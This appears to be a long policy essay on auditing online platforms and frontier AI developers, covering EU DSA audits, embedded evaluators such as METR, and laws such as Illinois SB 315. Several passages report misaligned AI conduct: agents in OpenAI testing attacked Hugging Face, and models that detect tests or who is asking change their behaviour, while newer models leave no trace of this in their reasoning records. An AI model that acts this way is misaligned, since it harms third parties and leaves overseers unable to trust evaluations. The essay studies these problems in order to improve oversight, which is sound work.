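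FTI showed that auditors can supply their own criteria. To check whether X's terms were written in clear language, it ran standard readability tests and disclosed its benchmark, so readers can judge whether it was too strict or too lenient.

The Commission has so far responded mainly by writing criteria itself, one subject at a time. In July 2025 it published guidelines on protecting minors. A platform that follows them does not rely on users to state their own age, verifies age where content is high-risk, and reviews the risks to minors every year and after significant changes. Uniform rules for collecting the data in transparency reports also took effect that month. Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that most companies in the third round compared their child protection with the guidelines, which they had not done a year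 earlier. The guidelines aren't binding, but they took effect much faster than a European standard could have.

Albert reported in December 2025 that the Commission had not formally said whether auditors may skip a duty that is under investigation. This is harder to excuse than the missing benchmarks, because defining "systemic risk" takes years, while the Commission could answer this question in a single page.

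### Audits and enforcement

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Act. It found that X had misled users by selling "verified" checkmarks, failed to keep a proper public archive of its advertisements, and obstructed researchers entitled to public data.

The decision contradicts FTI's audit on at least one of these points. Zornetta notes that FTI reviewed X's internal processes and concluded that X gave researchers the access they were due. The Commission looked at what happened to researchers who applied, and found that X interpreted the eligibility rules too narrowly, reviewed applications badly and gave access to too little data. FTI, which critics praise as the most demanding auditor of the first round, passed X on a duty that X was breaching, because it examined the procedure more closely than the outcome.

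X defended its advertising archive by citing the conclusions of the independent audit, but the Commission considered this argument and still found a breach. A favourable audit therefore does not give a platform a presumption of conformity like the one harmonised standards create under the AI Act. This seems right, since the audit criteria may come from the platform.

Audits are also less useful to the Commission when auditors give no opinion. In the first round, AliExpress's auditor gave no opinion on 19 duties, including those on systemic risk, because the Commission was investigating the platform. The Commission has since fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products.

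In Albert's account, the Commission bases its decisions on its own legal findings and can use audits as background. Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, describes a more modest use, in which the Commission and national regulators searched the first reports for the most common risks. After the fine, however, X promised to improve its advertising archive, give eligible researchers free access to public data and process their applications faster, and the Commission announced that an independent external audit would check the changes. That audit should be easier to do well than the yearly ones, because X's promises are specific enough to test.

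An audit may change nothing if no one enforces its findings. In the third round of audits, FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub still refuses to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected the argument, but only the Commission can penalise the company.

### The age of the results

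EY's first audit of YouTube covered the period from 28 August 2023 to 31 May 2024. The report became public in late November 2024, when its newest evidence was six months old. By the time the next report appeared a year later, that evidence was 18 months old.

By then, a parent or a regulator could learn little from EY's opinion about what YouTube was recommending. The opinion had not become false, because it described a period that was over, as a financial audit does.

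During the year, the Act requires a platform to do a new risk assessment before it launches a feature that is likely to have a "critical impact" on systemic risks. TikTok withdrew a rewards programme from the EU after apparently overlooking this step. The platform judges what counts as critical and does the assessment itself, and the rule does not trigger an audit. In the first round of audits, at least three auditors recommended that their clients write clearer policies on when to do these assessments. None of the three suggested a threshold or named a feature that should have been assessed.

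The first 19 services published their audits about 19 months after the Commission named them. If OpenAI follows the same timetable, it will publish ChatGPT's first audit around March 2028. By then, it will probably have replaced the models the audit describes.

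## Outside audits inside frontier AI companies

The DSA auditors will examine ChatGPT as a search engine, but many of the risks that worry AI researchers arise inside the company before it releases a model. To examine those risks, auditors need access to a developer's unreleased models, records and staff.

Brundage and colleagues published the fullest design for such audits in January 2026. Some of its authors work for organisations that test AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they would probably gain work if companies adopted it. The design is for frontier developers, whose systems are at most a year behind the world's best. Auditors would look at deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, the theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. In each area, they would check whether the company's statements are true and whether its practices meet the law,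 its own policies and industry best practice.

Auditors would examine the whole company, because a model can do harm even if the company never releases it. They would not examine customers, such as the hospital with the triage chatbot. But Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit of the hospital would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the chatbot's underlying model.

### Four levels of assurance

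Every auditor takes some things on trust. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditors rely on | What they can conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company tells them | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Yes, the best practice of early 2026 |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer company statements | Risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
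| AAL-3 | More direct checks and fewer assumptions | The same risks, with more confidence | No |
| AAL-4 | The fewest assumptions | That the company has not deceived them about anything important | No |

Audits at the higher levels tend to cost more and take longer, because the auditors verify more for themselves.

Suppose a developer states that it never trains its models on customers' private conversations. At the first level, auditors could read the company's list of training data and test whether its latest model can recite such conversations. They would probably miss a data set left off the list. At the second level, they could also interview engineers and compare the list with the company's training records. That would expose an honest mistake or a team that ignored the policy, but a company determined to deceive them could keep a second set of records. The third level would make such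 deception harder. At the fourth level, auditors might have to account for everything the company's computers had done in order to rule deception out.

The level describes the audit, not how safe the company is. A careless developer could fail an AAL-2 audit while a careful one passes at AAL-1. Customers may well misread the number as a safety grade, so a report should always give the level and the verdict together.

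### Different intervals for different findings

Brundage and colleagues propose more frequent checks for things that change faster. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so auditors would review them in depth at regular intervals. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Software would continuously monitor whatever can change overnight, such as a model's settings and the way it answers customers.

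For example, auditors might report in January that a safety committee can stop any release, that the current model rarely gives dangerous medical advice, and that a filter checks every answer. In March the company releases a new model. The finding on medical advice lapses until the auditors repeat the test, but the finding on the committee still holds. In April an engineer switches the filter off for one group of customers, and within minutes a monitoring program reports that the finding on the filter no longer holds.

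A developer, unlike a fund that rents a model, knows when the model changes, so the rule is much more practical here, as long as the developer has to tell the auditors about changes.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar ranking of how quickly findings go out of date. Findings about a model expire first, because both the model and the methods of attacking it change. Findings about the surrounding systems, such as access controls and logs, last longer, and findings about governance last longest. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements.

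Gomez and colleagues also rate model audits as the most expensive kind and the most likely to delay a release. They cite a 2024 estimate that major models came out about every 110 days. If an audit began on release day and took eleven weeks, its results would arrive only about a month before the next major model. Automated tests could reduce the cost and delay, but they work best for questions people have already thought to ask.

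### Testing just before release

Until recently, outside evaluators usually got access to a model shortly before its release and tested it for a particular danger. The developer summarised the results in a system card, a technical report that accompanies the model. METR tests for dangerous abilities, Apollo Research for scheming and deception, and a company called Irregular for skill at cyberattacks.

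According to Brundage and colleagues, tests by government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems that the developers fixed before releasing the models.

Testing only the final version of a model is not enough, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and some of the most severe risks of losing control may arise during that period. Safety also depends heavily on the company's procedures, such as how staff respond to worrying behaviour, which evaluators cannot learn about by querying the model.

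Models also increasingly detect that they are being tested. During a test of political flattery described in Fortune (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the evaluators, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." The evaluators themselves called the test "somewhat clumsy".

Apollo Research has an interest in this argument because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator. Its best evidence is an incident in the summer of 2026. Apollo thinks no test of a finished model could have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

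### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) calls the attack a "warning shot". While OpenAI was still investigating the attack, it brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually full account of an ex post audit at a frontier company. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July but ended up spending six, over three visits. After the first visit, they had questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data. After the second, they reported that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI gave them a broader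 set. They did not learn until the third visit that a word they had taken for a stage of a project was the name of an agent.

The extra visits improved the report, and METR credits OpenAI for offering them. The team had about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and how they reasoned. Three people could not read them all, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they say were often unreliable.

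METR published its findings on 26 August, about six weeks after the events, far quicker than the DSA audits. But OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and METR did not examine earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's plans for preventing a repeat. The public learned what the agents had done, but much less about why OpenAI had failed to prevent it or whether it has since fixed the problem.

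METR has since described what a thorough investigation would require, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Investigators would run the models themselves to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. They might also remove parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. This would take much longer than six days, so it makes sense to publish the basic facts first and the causes later.

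### Evaluators with desks at the company

METR's team had to learn in the middle of a crisis how OpenAI worked. Evaluators already working inside the company would have known whom to ask. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company permanently host such a team, with access like an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models.

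Amodei wants companies to slow the improvement of AI, and outsiders would need a way to confirm that they were. He compares outside evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to the plan without waiting for its competitors. The companies that signed a White House accord later that month also pledged to use outside auditors or evaluators.

A METR team had started work at Anthropic by 15 October, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic admits in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what embedded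 evaluators should see or how they should report it.

METR had already been working at Anthropic since August on a narrower question, how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At 40 hours a week, that is about 1,100 hours, a little over half the hours the AstraZeneca audit took. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use.

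METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. Its central calculation gave 1.9, and other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's access was arguably closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, although it examined one question rather than the whole company. Even with this access, METR could not produce a precise answer, because some of the uncertainty was in the evidence and Anthropic's own researchers shared it.

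### Who pays the evaluators

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf asks who will pay the embedded evaluators, and how much. If Anthropic's funders pay them as much as Anthropic's own staff earn, he argues, they will depend on the company's success. If somebody else pays them a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, where Karpf has seen entry-level posts advertised at around $400,000. He expects the result to resemble Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, whose books it audited.

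METR takes no fee from the companies it assesses, but it does accept free use of their models, which was worth about $400,000 in the OpenAI investigation. This is less of a worry than a fee because METR can't pay salaries with it, but METR did need the models to analyze OpenAI's failure.

METR also depends on being invited back. In a footnote to the OpenAI report, METR says its team knew the report might discourage companies from calling in outsiders after future incidents. It says this concern affected some decisions in drafting, editing and agreeing on redactions, though the team stands by its conclusions. The admission shows that refusing money does not make an evaluator fully independent.

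Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, and would impose a waiting period on people who move between auditing and industry. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to look for a lenient auditor. Anthropic's legislative proposal, described by The Decoder, goes further. It would require large developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and its system for rating and assigning evaluators would prevent "evaluator shopping".

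Assignment is the strongest of these remedies. If someone else had chosen the auditor, X could not have replaced FTI with one likely to withhold opinions. All frontier companies could pay for audits through a common fund that none of them controls.

Anthropic's current arrangements are harder to defend. It says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Anthropic should explain how Accenture can be a partner in a programme of that size and still meet this condition.

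### Colleagues, friends and critics

Even well-paid evaluators may find it hard to criticise people they see every day. For *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo predicts that evaluators with a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks will come to see the staff as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

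But Chiodo also says that auditors mainly need access to people, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none. The conversations that help auditors understand a company also make them friends with its staff. Keeping auditors out of the building would protect their independence but leave them with only documents to work from.

Some critics think METR was too close to Anthropic from the start. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated people at a client would usually count as having a conflict of interest.

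METR's published work is the best reply. In May, METR (2026) reviewed one of Anthropic's assessments of its own models' risks and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few participants. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

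A captured evaluator would probably have kept quiet about disagreements this substantial. But neither review threatened to stop a product. Nobody knows yet what METR would do, or what Anthropic would do to METR, if a finding put a major release at risk. Companies could reduce the danger of capture by rotating evaluators between firms and having their reports reviewed by colleagues who never work on site.

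Rotation would not give the evaluators any power. Karpf points out that supervisors work inside banks because governments require it, and that fines back them up. Anthropic, by contrast, can end METR's access at any time. This objection has no good answer while the arrangement is voluntary, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposed making embedded evaluators a legal requirement.

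### What the company can remove from a report

Under Amodei's proposal, as Krywko reports it, evaluators may publish their findings, but Anthropic may redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material. It may not redact a finding because it is unfavourable. Chiodo says a company that reserves the right to redact at the outset has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects political and commercial considerations to determine what gets redacted.

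The first big test was not encouraging. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is legitimate, and it may also be a safety reason here, since the report is about how quickly AI is accelerating.

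METR had negotiated the right to share its main conclusions freely, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether a finding depended on redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore tell which conclusions depend on redacted evidence, but they still have to take those conclusions on trust. OpenAI's redactions weakened the public report less. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others.

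A redacted audit can still correct a company's account of itself. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR, which had read the private version, calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's estimate but gave the wrong impression, and outsiders could not have known that without METR.

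Redactions alone are a poor reason to reject these audits, since financial auditors don't publish their clients' records either. But it is a problem that the company decides what to redact without outside review. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. If a regulator always received it, a company would gain much less by redacting too much.

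### Too few auditors

Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role. This seems too strict for an audit of a single question, since METR learned a lot at Anthropic with the equivalent of two and a half people. It is closer to right for an audit of the whole company, where a team of six would have to leave a great deal out.

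Money can help train more people, which is the main argument for Accenture's involvement. Brundage and colleagues suggest that small specialist organisations form consortia or subcontract to one another, so that one team covers security and another covers governance. They also warn that the number of auditors has to grow quickly without a loss of quality. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests save labour because less experienced people can run them once an expert has designed them.

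AI can also do some of the reading, but METR could not fully trust the agents it used in the OpenAI investigation. Auditors who rely on AI have to check a sample of its work by hand, which again requires experts.

### Models that recognise their testers

Putting more experts inside companies creates a problem that auditors have always had with people, who behave differently in front of an inspector. A study of about 1,000 transcripts, described in The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, found that leading models are surprisingly good at distinguishing tests from real use. In August 2026 the nonprofit lab Transluce reported that models also behave differently depending on who seems to be asking.

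Some software tells a model who the user is. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, gives the model the email address of anybody logged in to an Anthropic account. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues used this feature to present Claude with 280 identities: 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields, and 70 ordinary Americans as a baseline. For every identity, Claude had the same tasks. It had to predict its own behaviour in a dilemma, estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, grade an answer, and respond to a request that might be harmful.

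When the evaluator was a well-known person in AI, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve the problem. It also graded answers slightly more harshly. The invented colleagues produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so even unknown evaluators could have some effect if they work for certain employers.

Average effects this small would rarely change an audit's result, but some individuals had a much larger effect. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the model's confidence in its own behaviour fell by five points, and it was about seven points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. A model close to an audit's pass mark could therefore pass or fail depending on who had logged in.

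The researchers then tried Askell's name on 24 models from six families. Confidence fell in 22 of them, and in 16 the fall was statistically significant. Older models often mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning records, and GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of them. The latest GPT and Claude models mentioned it in fewer than 3%, although their behaviour still shifted. An auditor who searched the newer models' records for signs of recognition would find almost nothing and might wrongly conclude that the models treated everybody alike.

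An auditor can measure the effect by sending the same question under two names, a method economists used on employers in 2004. If the answers differ, those given to the ordinary user better indicate what customers will see. An audit report should at least state which identity the testers used.

This helps with names but not with tests that look artificial no matter who runs them. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't expect to be watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on the study, objects in Krywko's article that sampling real conversations cannot reveal a problem before it happens. Auditors probably need both invented tests, to look for new problems, and real conversations, to check whether the model behaves the same way outside the tests. Neither is a complete solution, and Steinhardt says of the problem, "We don't really know how to solve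 it as a field."

### An audit department inside the company

Outside evaluators can't examine everything, and companies will always hesitate to show them certain secrets. Gomez and colleagues therefore propose that frontier companies also set up internal audit departments, which banks and listed companies have had for decades. Such a department reports directly to the board, so the managers whose work it examines cannot suppress its findings. It should also have unrestricted access to information.

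Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone provides such assurance about how frontier companies are run. Outside evaluators mostly test models, and security certificates cover only security. An internal auditor could check whether the committee that approves releases had read the test results before it voted, or whether former employees could still open files containing model weights. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already asks signatories to make someone responsible for this kind of assurance and to report the results to the board.

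Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed department, led by a chief audit executive who works for the company and supported by outside specialists. The company can then keep its most sensitive information within a small group while the outsiders supply expertise and some independence. It could also let the specialists read secret documents in a secure room but not take copies away.

An internal audit department is a poor substitute for outside auditors. Karpf's objection applies even more strongly to internal auditors, because they depend on the company for their salaries and careers. Reporting to the board helps only if the board is willing to overrule the chief executive, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving, founder-led companies. The public would not normally see the internal auditors' reports.

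A company's internal audit department could make outside auditors' work much more effective by coordinating it, as AstraZeneca's department did. It could keep a list of every recommendation from outside auditors and tell the board each month which ones managers had not carried out. It could also monitor the facts that earlier findings depend on and tell the outside auditors as soon as one of them changed. To do that, it would need the right to contact them without asking the chief executive first.

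## Laws and pledges that require outside audits of frontier developers

No law requires Anthropic to give METR's evaluators access, so it can end that access at any time. Starting in 2028, however, an Illinois law will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that no other state has done this. Six companies, including Anthropic, have also promised the White House to each hire an auditor by 31 December 2026.

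| | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | The same | Companies that sign; the safety chapter covers the most capable general-purpose models | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX |
| Outside check | None compulsory | Yearly audit | Outside tests of models, with exceptions | An auditor or evaluator checks safety controls |
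| Criteria | The company's own safety framework | The law's disclosure duties and the company's own framework | The code, and risk limits that the company sets | Controls and minimum standards that the company sets |
| Timing | Report by the day of release; incidents within 15 days | Report by the day of release; audit every year; incidents within 72 hours | Tests before release; reports on top models updated at least every six months, with exceptions | No date for finishing an audit |
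| Who sees the results | The public sees the framework and release reports | The same, plus a redacted audit report | The EU's AI Office; the public gets summaries where needed | A committee of the company's board |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 | AI Act duties August 2025; fines August 2026 | Signed 29 September 2026 |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | None under the code; €15 million or 3% of turnover under the AI Act | None |

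MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the laws in California, New York and Illinois have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement, except that Illinois also requires an outside audit.

Only the EU code calls for an outside check before release. In California and Illinois, the developer must write its own report by the day of release, and the Illinois audit comes later. The accord covers both training and deployment, so its auditors could start before a release, but they don't have to. All four sets of rules largely hold a company to its own promises.

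### What an Illinois auditor will check

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The act does not cover biased hiring software or chatbots that encourage addiction.

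Each large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model could be dangerous, protects unreleased models from theft, and handles risks from using models internally. Another subject is how the company incorporates national and international standards, so new standards can influence the frameworks without a change in the law.

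Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model on 100 tasks that involve expert knowledge of biological weapons, and to hold back any model that completes more than 20. The latest model completes 17, and the company releases it. The auditor reads the test records, confirms the number, and reports that the company complied, but does not assess whether 20 was a safe limit.

The next model completes 30. If the company releases it anyway, it breaks its own framework and can be fined. But it can instead raise the limit to 40, publish the new framework with a justification within 30 days, and then release the model. The auditor may again have to report that the company complied. The big online platforms had a similar advantage, as when EY accepted Meta's own definition of a "timely" reply.

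The auditor does have some criteria that the company can't rewrite. A framework that leaves out one of the ten subjects breaks the law. So does a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made it reasonably and in good faith. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. With these criteria, an auditor would catch a company that ignores its framework, but not one that carefully follows a weak framework of its own.

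### How quickly the Illinois audits will age

Illinois requires a developer to retain an auditor each year, and a new release does not trigger an audit. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. If that is still true, each audit will cover about three models, and some will be out of use before anyone reads the report. The law also doesn't limit how long an audit may take, so the first public report may not appear until 2029.

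Two other duties partly fill the gap. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. It must also report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

However, the definition of an incident is narrow. It covers only death, injury or catastrophic harm, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. No injuries were reported when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so a similar attack would be reportable only if it involved this kind of deception, and the company could argue that the risk of catastrophe had not materially increased. The narrow definition also matters for audits, because incidents are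 the most obvious reason to start one early.

### Who will read the reports, and what happens next

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can. The auditor sees the unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes.

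State officials get the redacted report too. Another clause protects unredacted reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so lawmakers apparently expected officials to obtain some, but no clause requires a developer to provide one. This is a serious omission, given how heavily Anthropic redacted METR's assessment. The legislature could fix it by adding one sentence.

The auditor must recommend improvements when the company has not followed the law's requirements. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform must respond publicly to each recommendation. Illinois developers can ignore an auditor's recommendations unless doing so breaks the law or their own framework.

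The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* lets only the state's attorney general seek fines from a company that has no audit, publishes a deficient document or breaks its own framework. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. Delaying a major model by a few weeks could cost a developer far more, so bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent.

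Illinois should find it easier to spot missing audits than New York City, where nobody could tell which employers the hiring law covered. From January 2027, every large frontier developer that operates in Illinois must file a statement with the state's emergency management agency, which will publish a list of the companies that have filed. Developers that don't file can be fined $1,000 a day. Developers' fees also pay to run the scheme, so the agency will have less reason than the city to cite a lack of money for not enforcing the law.

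### The case for trusting first

California's SB 53 does not require an audit. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, explains the reasoning in terms of an "evidence dilemma" facing lawmakers. If they act early, they may lock in bad rules, and if they wait for evidence, people may suffer serious harm in the meantime.

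SB 53 is meant to produce the missing evidence. Companies know the most about their models, so the law leaves it to them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims. A state that knows little about frontier models could easily prescribe the wrong test. Published frameworks at least show outsiders what each company considers a good test, and legislators can draw on several years of frameworks and incident reports when they write the next law.

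SB 53 relies mainly on incident reports, confidential summaries of risks from internal use, and whistleblower protections. These can expose a false claim after something has gone wrong or an employee has spoken up, but they don't require an outsider to verify the developer's claims. METR could correct Anthropic's public risk report only because it had read the private version.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, argues for an outside check because, without assurance, the minimum level of safety rests on promises developers make themselves. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as part of a broader shift from transparency to verification. But the audit checks only whether the company did what it said it would do, so it doesn't resolve the advocacy group's objection that a developer's promises may be too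 weak.

Judging companies by their own promises can also encourage them to promise less. The developer in the example is safer from a fine if its framework says it will "consider" delaying a dangerous model than if it names a limit of 20 tasks. Publishing the frameworks counteracts this a little, because customers and journalists can compare them. A minimum standard would do more if somebody kept it up to date.

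Singer, Ziosi and colleagues concede that California should do more than SB 53. They want the state to build up the organisations that evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Several contributors have since taken jobs at organisations with an interest in the outcome, including one at Anthropic and one at the California emergency office. The report discloses these moves, and its main admission, that California's ability to verify needs strengthening, does little to make either employer look good.

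Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that developers report to the federal government every quarter on how far they have automated their own research, using figures that an auditor could check, and report any material change within four business days. The group singles out this capability because it is the most likely to make AI advance too fast for any fixed schedule for reviewing standards. Auditors could use the quarterly figures to decide when to return early.

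### The European code

The EU AI Act sets separate duties for makers of general-purpose models, and these were not postponed when the rules for high-risk systems were. Makers of the most capable models, generally those trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". No harmonised standard covered these duties, so the Commission had independent experts lead the drafting of a code of practice. They finished it in July 2025 after about ten months, much less time than JTC 21 took to produce its first standard.

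A company that signs the code's safety chapter writes a framework, much as in California, and sends the AI Office a report on each model's risks before release. It must also have qualified outsiders test the model. It can skip this test in two main cases: if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or safer, or if it finds no suitable evaluators after a proper search. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

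The code handles change better than the Illinois law. Signatories must update a report when they have reason to believe that its conclusions no longer hold, which works like a validity condition. They must also update reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions. But they have to notice the change themselves, and they still decide how much risk is acceptable.

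The public gets only summaries, and only where they help to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office sees much more and can penalise breaches of the Act, whether or not a company has signed the code. The evidence goes to a regulator, whereas under the Illinois law and the accord the company chooses the outside auditor who judges it.

### The White House accord

The accord is two pages long. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, companies should set up four layers of protection:

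1. Controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that the company acts on them.

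The structure is sensible, and it resembles the internal audit function that Gomez and colleagues recommend. It also makes the board committee responsible for making sure problems get fixed, while the Illinois law puts no named group in charge of this. But the accord creates no legal duties. President Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. A company that breaks its promise risks embarrassment and perhaps a stricter law later, since the accord says its measures may eventually belong in legislation.

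The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates the six companies have now accepted. By 31 December 2026, each will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. Stan points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore keep its promise by signing a contract on 30 December, even if it never received a report.

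The companies will also choose their auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, so an auditor may agree to a fee and a scope without knowing the criteria. A careful auditor could use that month to help make the standards testable, but it would then be auditing against criteria it had helped to write.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a similar problem in OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for a federal law that includes outside audits. According to the institute, the proposal's duties look like a list but have to be carried out in order, because audits and comparable safety reports depend on earlier steps that OpenAI left out. For the accord, somebody first has to decide what the controls must achieve and who is competent to check them.

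Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord leaves open who may do the assessments, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules on who may audit, but the objection is correct. A firm that had designed a developer's safety controls could apparently be hired to assess them.

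The accord, a voluntary pledge with no date for an audit report, probably won't replace the Illinois law either. Illinois will let a developer follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, but only if it requires outside audits at least roughly as strict as the state's own. Illinois governor JB Pritzker, quoted by Capitol News Illinois, said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been "unwilling".

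### Who may call themselves an auditor

Illinois law sets more rules than the accord on who may audit. The auditor must be competent and have experience of employing or hiring experts in frontier safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and doesn't need the state's approval for its choice. The law doesn't define "financial interest" or mention consulting work like Arthur Andersen's for Enron.

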